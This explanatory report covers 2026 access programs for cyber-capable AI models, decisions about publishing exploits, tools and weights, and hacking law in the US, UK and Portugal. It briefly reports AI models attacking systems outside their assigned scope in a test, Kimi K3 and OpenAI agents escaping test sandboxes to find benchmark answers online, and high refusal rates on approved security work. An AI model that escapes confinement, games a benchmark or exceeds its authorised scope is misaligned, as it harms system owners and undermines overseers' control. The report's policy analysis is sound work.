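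OpenAI added models trained for security work, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, which entered a limited preview on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised its program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for exploit work. Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, made Mythos models available in all of them, and announced that Glasswing's members would move to the highest tier.

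OpenAI released the newest addition, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

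OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks. This restriction may hold back less than it appears to, because Daybreak Red already includes looser safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

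### The tiers in late 2026

The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's help pages, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. None of the companies uses the seven stages of testing, so the stages given here are an interpretation of each company's description of the permitted work. Red teaming means imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences.

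| Tier | Permitted work | Stages | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | One to four, and part of five | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | One to seven | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | The same work on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques | One to seven | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
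| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, patch validation | One to four, and perhaps part of five | Organisations, governments and adult individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit validation and development | One to seven | Organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals |
| Google: Fairwind | Finding and fixing flaws, reverse engineering, malware analysis, authorized threat simulation | One to five, and probably six and seven | Organisations, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms |

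Most tiers require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware security key, doesn't work on a fake login page.

| Tier | Proof required | Account security |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | MFA, and weekly replacement of API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) |
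| Red Team Access | The same, plus evidence of professional testing | Phishing-resistant MFA, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Daybreak Blue | Identity verification for individuals; business checks for organisations | A physical security key for individuals; administrators choose the users in organisations |
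| Daybreak Red | Separate approval and stronger verification | Single sign-on, and approved network addresses for programs that use GPT-6 Cyber |
| Fairwind | A background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record | Phishing-resistant MFA and individual logins |

Monitoring and prohibitions vary more by company than by tier.

| Company | Monitoring | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|
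| Anthropic | Keeps users' data by default, and people review automated warnings | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything with a stated malicious aim |
| OpenAI | Monitors use, and approval doesn't exempt a customer from data retention | Malicious or unauthorized activity, exceeding an authorization, and giving customers or outsiders access |
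| Google | Requires each organisation to track its employees' access and use | Sharing or reselling access, and work outside defence and academic research |

Anthropic's ban on denial of service is hard to apply to a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, because triggering the flaw is itself a denial-of-service attack. The ban makes most sense for live systems, since crashing an isolated copy harms nobody, but Anthropic doesn't make that distinction in its list.

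The companies also differ in what users get once they are approved. Anthropic gives all three tiers the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, and varies only the safeguards. OpenAI varies the models too. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them, so most defenders in the program can't use OpenAI's newest general models with looser limits. Google at first emphasized a cheap model for scanning large amounts of code. Shao reports that it now also gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

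Approval rarely covers a whole company. At OpenAI, an administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and Codex app users then switch it on themselves. Anthropic advises companies to give exploit access only to their offensive testers and no special access to staff who do no security work. These limits reduce the number of people who could misuse the looser safeguards or lose a password that unlocks them.

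### Validation on both sides of the boundary

Exploit validation means confirming a reported flaw by exploiting it under controlled conditions. Anthropic allows vulnerability triage (deciding which reports matter) and validation under Defense Access, the lowest tier, but requires Red Team Access for exploit development.

A company might receive a report of a flaw in its file server. If the report includes a working exploit, as Luna Tong's report to curl did, a defender could run it on an isolated copy and ask Claude to explain the result, which fits the description of Defense Access. If the report contains only a written argument, the defender may need a new exploit to test the claim, and writing one is Red Team work, even though the purpose and the resulting proof are the same.

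Anthropic's descriptions don't specify how much of an exploit a Defense user may build. An input that crashes the program is probably acceptable, since even the public Fable 5.1 sometimes writes such inputs. The uncertain cases fall between a crash and full control, such as an input that retrieves a harmless marker from a protected file. A company's security team might call this validation, while Xiao and colleagues would call it an exploit.

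OpenAI has moved this boundary. When GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI described the middle level of access as covering "vulnerability triaging and validation". Blue, which replaced that level, covers triage and the validation of patches. OpenAI lists "exploit validation or development" under Red. It treats validating a security finding as ordinary application security work, which users can do with a standard account and no approval.

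These categories are hard to keep apart. Heldt and colleagues found that a patch could stop the original exploit and still fail against another. Someone with Blue access can test a patch against the original exploit, but a thorough test may require a new exploit, which belongs in Red. A large company can have its red team do this, but a company without one has to accept the weaker test or hire someone who has access.

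There is still a reason to put the boundary here. Helping a defender understand an exploit that arrives with a report adds little to what an attacker could do, because the exploit already exists. But an attacker could reuse a new exploit against every machine that hasn't installed the fix.

### A small testing firm applies to Anthropic

A six-person penetration testing firm that registered as a business three years ago might test web applications for local companies and want Claude to help develop exploits. If it pays for a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, it would first have to move to Claude Enterprise or to Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers.

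One administrator applies for the whole firm and gives its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator may also have to show photo identification and take a live selfie. The firm declares that it has the security controls required for Red Team Access. Its testers can only use devices that the firm owns or controls. The firm must replace API keys at least every seven days, and must turn them off to use this tier in Claude Console.

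Next the firm has to prove that it does professional testing. One item in its own name would be enough:

- authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams
- a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

The firm has none of these, because it has spent its time on confidential work for clients. Anthropic has a separate route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

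- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm meets all four conditions, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval. A firm in its first year or with only one certified tester would not qualify by this route, however good its work. But a firm with a single recent CVE credit would not need to meet the four conditions. Because AI tools now find many flaws, such a credit may be weaker evidence of a firm's skill than it once was.

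Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets that tier while it waits for a Red Team decision. Anthropic aims to review Defense applications in two days.

Initial approval for Red Team Access covers only security work on the firm's own systems and independent research, such as looking for software flaws that a company pays rewards for finding. To use the model for clients, the firm must also register its testing as a "managed service", explain how the service works and name a company officer who signs off on it. This review takes about another week. Clients may then receive finished reports that the firm's staff have checked, but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Serving clients without this approval could get the firm removed from the program.

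The firm can then turn on access for a dedicated workspace and add the testers named in its application. Every administrator counts towards the 75-user limit, which a firm of six won't reach. A company that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it removes some users.

None of these steps checks whether the next client has agreed to a test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its evidence list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, and a contract from an earlier job can't show that a new client has consented. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but the firm is responsible for its own compliance.

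The firm would find it harder to use the other two programs for client work. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, but OpenAI limits it to a customer's own authorized work and excludes "externally offered security services". OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner program. Fairwind applicants go through a Google Cloud account team, and members may give access only to their internal security teams.

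### Researchers and maintainers outside the programs

People who work alone can get the lower tiers but not the ones for exploit development. Anthropic accepts independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who look for flaws for rewards) only for Defense Access. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue but not Red, although it has made some exceptions. Individuals cannot apply for Fairwind.

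O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while the open-source projects they depend on cannot. The volunteers who maintain those projects then receive reports of flaws found with other people's tools.

Developers have responded mainly with money and help. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for groups that secure open-source software, and OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits. Open-source maintainers can request subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but approval isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review AI findings and help fix the flaws, so maintainers don't have to sort through every report themselves.

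This answers O'Shei's objection better for maintainers than for independent researchers. A maintainer can usually repair a flaw without an exploit, and Defense Access is open to individuals on a Pro plan, so compliance costs are not the main obstacle for them. A researcher may have to develop an exploit to convince a company that a flaw lets attackers run code, and credits don't help if the researcher can't apply for the tier that allows it.

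### Companies deciding who may defend

Vetting also gives a few AI companies power over who can use the strongest defensive tools. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which could favour large companies over a local testing firm. Both companies sell the service they restrict, although OpenAI says buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

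The companies have limited their discretion in some ways. Anthropic publishes detailed evidence requirements, relies partly on outside accreditation, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. The small firm can see what to improve, but the same company decides again. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for such large security projects. That body could also hear appeals, though Anthropic didn't propose this.

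The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, and its June 2026 order interrupted access to Anthropic's models for everyone. Government involvement makes decisions about access less private, but a power company in another country may need US approval to test its own grid with these tools.

### Approved accounts as targets

An attacker who can't pass the checks could steal an account from someone who has. The thief would get a model with looser safeguards and might also find the owner's reports of unfixed flaws.

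The account rules make credentials harder to steal and limit the use of stolen ones. A physical security key defeats most fake login pages, and a stolen API key soon stops working if the owner replaces it weekly. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for Defense Access and ban long-lived API keys. By default, OpenAI rejects requests to the GPT-6 Cyber API from networks the customer hasn't registered, so a copied key doesn't work from other networks.

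These measures work less well against an attacker who takes over an approved tester's computer, because the requests then come from an approved account and network. Managed devices and malware protection make this harder, but Anthropic requires both only for Specialized Access. Anthropic also relies partly on what organisations say about their own security. Monitoring might reveal a sudden change in how someone uses the model, but exploit development is normal for these accounts, so the attacker's requests may not stand out.

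Monitoring creates another risk because it usually requires the developer to keep conversations that may contain exploits for unfixed flaws. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI generally requires a separate safety process for GPT-6 Cyber projects that keep no data.

### Vetted users who exceed their scope

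A vetted user can still attack a system without permission, deliberately or by mistake. OpenAI's rules forbid using its services "in excess of granted authorization", so a tester hired to examine one server isn't allowed to attack another. But OpenAI may learn of a violation only from its monitoring or a complaint, after the damage has happened.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to reduce the chance that the model exceeds its scope on its own. In a test described by Riley, which draws on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task surrounded by supporting services deliberately made easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs (about one in 1,400), compared with 5.51% (one in 18) for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

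That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the 2026 accidents, although a test can't include everything on a real network that might lead a model out of scope. The test also assumes that the user has described the scope truthfully. If a tester lists someone else's server, a model that stays within scope will attack it.

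## Publishing tools, exploit code and model weights

OpenAI can close the account of a tester who attacks the wrong server. If it had published the model's weights, the tester could keep using their own copy. Anyone who publishes something that could help attackers therefore has to consider everyone who might ever use it, including people with better tools than exist today.

### Four things to publish

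A security researcher or AI company might publish a scanner, an agent framework, an exploit for a particular flaw, or a model's weights. An agent framework here means software that lets a language model use attack tools in sequence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and powerful enough computers can run the model and change it.

| Item | What withholding it achieves | How easily others can rebuild it |
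|---|---|---|
| A scanner | Very little, because attackers already have free scanners, while owners lose a way to find their own flaws | Easily |
| An agent framework that exploits flaws | Attackers have to connect the model and tools themselves, which mainly slows the less skilled | Fairly easily, because most of the parts are already public |
| An exploit for one flaw | Owners get time to install the fix | In minutes for a missing permission check, but with much more work for a hardened browser |
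| The weights of a capable model | The developer keeps its classifiers, identity checks and monitoring in place | Only with a large training budget, although rival companies may publish a similar model within months |

Publishing weights also makes the other three kinds of withholding less effective. A framework can do only what its model can do, and a capable open-weight model can help someone rebuild an exploit that a researcher kept private. Withholding exploits and frameworks will therefore delay attackers less as open-weight models improve.

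### HexStrike AI and Villager

HexStrike AI is an open-source framework that appeared on GitHub in 2025. According to Particle News, it combines more than 150 security tools and AI agents, and automatically retries steps that fail. Its creator, Muhammad Osama, says it is for defenders and comes without ready-made zero-day exploits. Leaving exploits out limits HexStrike much less than it limited SATAN, because the model connected to HexStrike may be able to write them.

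A month after its release, HexStrike had more than 1,800 stars (bookmarks) and over 400 forks (copies that other people can change), according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws*. These copies would remain even if Osama deleted the original.

The security company Check Point warned about criminal use of HexStrike in *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (Check Point Research, 2025). It cited "dark web chatter" about using the framework against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that manages traffic into company networks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some forum users claimed to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike, and that some offered others a list of apparently vulnerable devices.

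This is evidence that criminals were talking about HexStrike, but only weak evidence that they broke into anything with it. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes the material as screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors", who may exaggerate to impress buyers. A compromised NetScaler device wouldn't prove that HexStrike was used, since attackers can exploit the same flaws with other tools. Particle News reports that Check Point and others acknowledged having little direct proof.

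The dates are also hard to reconcile. Check Point Research says the chatter began within hours of HexStrike's release. But Daily Security Review puts the release about a month before the reports, and Citrix disclosed the flaws only the week before the reports. Check Point may have meant the release of a later version.

These doubts disappeared as the story spread. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states as fact that the attacks resulted in "real-world security breaches". Anyone using that database to count incidents would include forum claims as confirmed break-ins.

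Villager, a similar framework from the Chinese developer Cyberspike, raised the same concern in September 2025. The security company Straiker reported about 11,000 downloads from the Python registry PyPI. Download counts are even weaker evidence than forum posts, because they include downloads by testers, curious programmers and automated systems that copy the whole registry.

The print-server campaign of August 2026 is much better documented, but it does not show how often attackers use published frameworks. It may never be possible to determine this from victims' logs, which usually show the requests that reached a server but rarely the program that planned them. The number of known cases is therefore probably lower than the real number.

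### Benchmarks without the answers

Researchers who test exploitation also have to decide what to publish. Other researchers need the test to check and extend the work, but running it produces exploits that may work on real systems.

Zhang and colleagues published the software that runs their MobileCybench benchmark, along with its 13 Android app environments and 495 probes. A probe runs after an attempted attack and automatically checks whether the attack broke one of the app's security rules, without showing how to carry out such an attack. For example, the home-automation app Home Assistant can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so one probe checks whether another app has falsified the phone's location.

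They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, which could give an attacker a working exploit against the tested versions. They also withheld most of their reference vulnerabilities. Each pairs a flawed version of an app with a repaired one, so comparing the two would reveal the flaw. They released the five that were already public and ready to run, and plan to add others as fixes come out.

The project had a practical reason for caution. It had uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, of which maintainers had patched seven and acknowledged another five by the time of the paper.

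Other people could still rebuild some of the withheld exploits by running an agent in the published environments. Each original run took at most two hours, and different agents often found the same flaws, with three flaws accounting for 57 of the 124 successful runs. An attacker could even use the probes to check which attempts had worked. But the apps are open source, so a determined attacker could have set up a similar test without the benchmark. Withholding the exploits mainly forces an attacker to spend time and money, and gives maintainers a chance to finish their repairs first.

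Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym from safer material, using only flaws from public sources that maintainers had already patched. Some of the Linux kernel flaws came with complete exploits, which the researchers reduced to inputs that only trigger the flaw. An agent given the complete exploit would have had nothing to build, so this made the test meaningful, but it kept little secret because the exploits were already in a public collection. The researchers said they would withhold any new flaws or techniques until a patch was available or 90 days had passed.

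Their paper explains how they packaged the 898 tasks, but it doesn't give a download address or state which parts are public. The main experiments ran under OpenAI's and Anthropic's approved-access programs, with the usual filters off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

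Someone with the benchmark and an ordinary OpenAI account would therefore have gained little from that model. An open-weight model would lack this protection, because whoever runs it decides whether to use filters.

### Disclosure when flaws arrive in bulk

Coordinated disclosure gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before the public learns about it. The finder reports the flaw privately and agrees to wait, often for up to 90 days, before publishing details. The finder can decide separately about the exploit, and may publish it later than the description or not at all.

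Withholding an exploit after the fix comes out gives users more time to install the fix, though attackers may work out an exploit from the fix itself. It also prevents defenders from using the exploit to test temporary defences or write reliable scanner checks.

A fixed disclosure deadline works less well when AI finds many flaws at once. Suppose a company reports 40 flaws to a small project on the same day, and the maintainers fix one every three days. After 90 days, they have fixed 30, and the details of the other 10 become public. With a 45-day deadline, which Anthropic plans to use for its less serious findings, 25 would be unfixed. The company could grant extensions or send its reports more slowly, but either would give attackers more time to find the same flaws.

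Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who need it. Project Glasswing's original rules barred partners from sharing their findings outside the project. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners themselves had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part.

Anthropic changed the rules in May 2026 to let partners reveal that they belong to the project and share findings, tools, advice and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public. Lawmakers had argued that the restrictions put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

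Partners still have to follow responsible-disclosure practices, which means allowing time for a patch and leaving out details that attackers could use. For example, a bank can warn a smaller bank to disconnect a vulnerable product without sending it the exploit. But partners decide what to share, and even a short warning can reveal a simple flaw.

### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to reduce what its model could do before publishing the weights. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with weights to follow by 4 November.

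During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data used partway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

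Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test, described in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026). The tasks use real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to write an exploit that runs code in an isolated environment and retrieves a marker, which corresponds to stage five. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results.

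| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new training would have raised the score to 57.2 percentage points above Kimi K3's. Removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, so the released model kept about five-sixths of it.

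Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% per attempt with the material and 43% without it. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but an attacker whose model fails more often spends more time and money.

This comparison is more informative than the one between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because Moonshot trained its two versions the same way apart from the removed material. The result supports the view that exploitation depends heavily on general programming skill, and that a developer can't eliminate most of a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities by removing hacking lessons late in training.

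Removing such material from the start of training might work better. K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtering the later training couldn't remove what K3 had learned. The result also comes from only one experiment, on a test that Moonshot designed.

Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost skill. Antipov points out that anyone with the weights can train the model further on specialised data. Since Moonshot removed only a small part of the ability, an attacker may not need to restore it.

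### Staying behind the frontier

According to Maier, Moonshot's goal was to avoid publishing weights that advanced the limits of AI hacking, not to make K3.1 Pro harmless. Moonshot said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access would help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

According to self-reported figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released version scored below it. The filtering therefore reduced uplift, because the release added less to what attackers could already get from open models.

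This comparison of an open model with closed ones leaves out the closed models' safeguards, though, such as the classifiers that stop Fable from writing exploits. A somewhat less capable open-weight model without such safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this concern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out stages six and seven. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the most difficult network,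 although two newer OpenAI models had.

Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. No human defenders were trying to stop the models, and AISI cautions that the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it or bypass its safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs on MobileCybench, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work.

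Open-weight models have improved quickly. A joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, published by NIST, found that the earlier Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in another simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits either. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in attack skills, compared with six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The new results suggest the gap has stayed about the same since July.

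Mythos 5 appeared in June, and people could download a comparable model in November. A company that keeps its weights private gives defenders roughly those months of extra time. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The same release helps some defenders whom the access programs leave out. An independent researcher who can't apply for Daybreak Red can use K3.1 Pro to develop an exploit, and a company can use it to examine private code without sending the code to anyone. Both need substantial hardware or a hosting service, since the model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

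They also have to confine the model themselves. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI could respond by changing its own network and monitoring. Moonshot can publish advice or a safer version, but it can't make everyone who has downloaded the weights follow the advice or switch versions.

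## How the law treats scanning, exploitation and hacking tools

People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can ignore Moonshot's advice, but they still have to obey the law. Under criminal law, whether accessing a computer is legal depends mostly on whether its owner authorized the access, and only sometimes on the technique used. For example, running an exploit with the owner's permission is usually legal, while logging in with a stolen password is a crime.

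Suppose a researcher suspects that a free program for running online shops lacks a permission check. The researcher reads the program's public source code, then sends a few ordinary requests to a stranger's shop to see whether it runs the flawed version. To prove the flaw, the researcher then enters another customer's order number and opens the order. The shop hasn't given permission, and the researcher only wants to warn it.

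| Act | United States | United Kingdom | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the public source code | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Probing the shop's server | Probably legal if any visitor could make the same requests | Probably legal, unless the researcher is trying to gain access that they know is unauthorized | Not punishable if the researcher follows the rules for security research |
| Opening the order to prove the flaw | Possibly a crime, but federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith research | Probably a crime, with no defence for good-faith research | Possibly protected, if the researcher does no more than the proof requires |

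The researcher could also install the program on their own machine and exploit it there. Although this is stage five, it is usually legally safer than probing a stranger's server at stage three, because it involves nobody else's computer.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. A separate provision makes it a crime to deliberately damage a computer, so crashing a server can be illegal even if the attacker obtains no information. Victims can also sue under the Act.

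In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided what "exceeds authorized access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled 6–3 that this did not break the Act, because he was entitled to see the information, whatever his reason for looking. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot access a system, or a particular area within it.

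By that test, the researcher's probe is probably legal, because the shop's public pages are open to everyone. In an earlier case, *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court also found that a port scan, which checks what services a machine offers, did not violate the Act when it caused no damage.

Opening the order is harder to classify. Getting past a password means passing a closed gate, but this shop has no check to get past. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the court did not say how someone must get around a gate to break the law. In a similar case, a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer in 2012 over a program that collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses by changing an identification number in requests to AT&T's website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 without settling the question, because prosecutors had brought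 the case in the wrong state.

### Good-faith research and federal prosecutors

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The policy, in *9-48.000* of the department's manual, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and must use what they learn mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not count as good faith.

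The definition doesn't mention exploitation or any other technique. If the researcher opens one order, keeps no data and tells the shop, that probably counts as good faith. Downloading every order would be much harder to defend, although it uses the same flaw.

Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service by scanning it isn't enough for a federal charge. But if the shop sends a clear written demand to stop, and the researcher receives and understands it, the department will treat later access as unauthorized and could prosecute even a harmless probe.

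A defendant can't enforce the policy in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent the shop from suing. The manual still contained the 2022 version in May 2026. The policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, which would be difficult if an AI agent broke in without anyone intending it to.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept authorization as the legal test. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally.

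### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* aims to secure computer material "against unauthorised access or modification". Its basic offence is making a computer perform any function in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorized, even if the attempt fails. Another offence covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer. Recklessness is enough for this offence, so a tester who crashes a server without intending to could still commit it.

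Good motives are not a defence. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal online and then worried that the website was fraudulent. He tested it by altering a web address to request a location outside the public pages. The test failed and did no damage, but the court still fined him £400.

Prosecutors can decide that a case isn't in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that when a researcher told a senior police officer about having entered a criminal's network, the officer said not to worry because prosecutors had this discretion. Researchers object that they can't build a business or get insurance on an informal assurance.

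Campaigners have sought reform since January 2020, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly. In May 2026, the government announced plans to amend the Act. Sources told The Record that the proposed defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. It would also apply only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, who number about 300 in a workforce of nearly 70,000.

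Under that proposal, whether a test qualified would depend on the technique used. A researcher could use a probe like David Chan's test for Heartbleed, which revealed the flaw without triggering it. But the researcher couldn't open an order to confirm that the shop's check was missing, and owners often demand such proof before they act. Accredited researchers would also have to carry out tests personally, and the proposal didn't address whether a test by an AI agent would qualify.

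The final defence may be broader. On 9 December 2026, the Cabinet Office promised a defence that would let security companies "test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution" (*Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"*, 2026). Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The government has not yet published the bill, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

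### Portugal's protection for researchers

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that some security research without the system owner's permission is no longer punishable. Researchers' only aim must be to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them, and they may not seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings. They must report each flaw immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and they have ten days after the flaw is fixed to delete any data they obtained.

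The law also excludes denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and malware, and it limits researchers to what they must do to find the flaw. Opening a single order might meet that limit, but changing the order would not.

The researcher also loses protection if the test disrupts the service, and disruption isn't always predictable. The scanners that crashed HP's iLO 2 devices were checking for a flaw those devices didn't have. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, objects to a similar draft law in Latvia because the draft bases protection partly on what happens to the system, "which nobody fully controls". It favors a test based on the researcher's conduct and intent.

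### Supplying hacking tools

Someone can publish an exploit without ever accessing another person's computer, so laws against unauthorized access may not cover them. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to criminalize making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, if the person intends it to be used for such a crime. The article excludes tools for authorized testing or protecting a computer, and countries may opt out of parts of it.

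The treaty's drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. They thought the offence would be too hard to prove if it covered only tools made exclusively for crime, but would include ordinary security software if it covered every tool criminals could use. A read-only scanner falls outside the offence fairly easily. A framework like Metasploit contains real exploits, but its large legitimate market makes it hard to describe as designed primarily for crime, and a general AI model is even harder to describe that way.

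The UK's offence, in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, is broader. It covers making or supplying any "article", including a program or data, intending that someone will use it to commit an offence under the Act. It also covers supplying one while "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A researcher who posts a working exploit for thousands of unpatched shops may well believe that some readers will misuse it, even if the researcher means the post for defenders.

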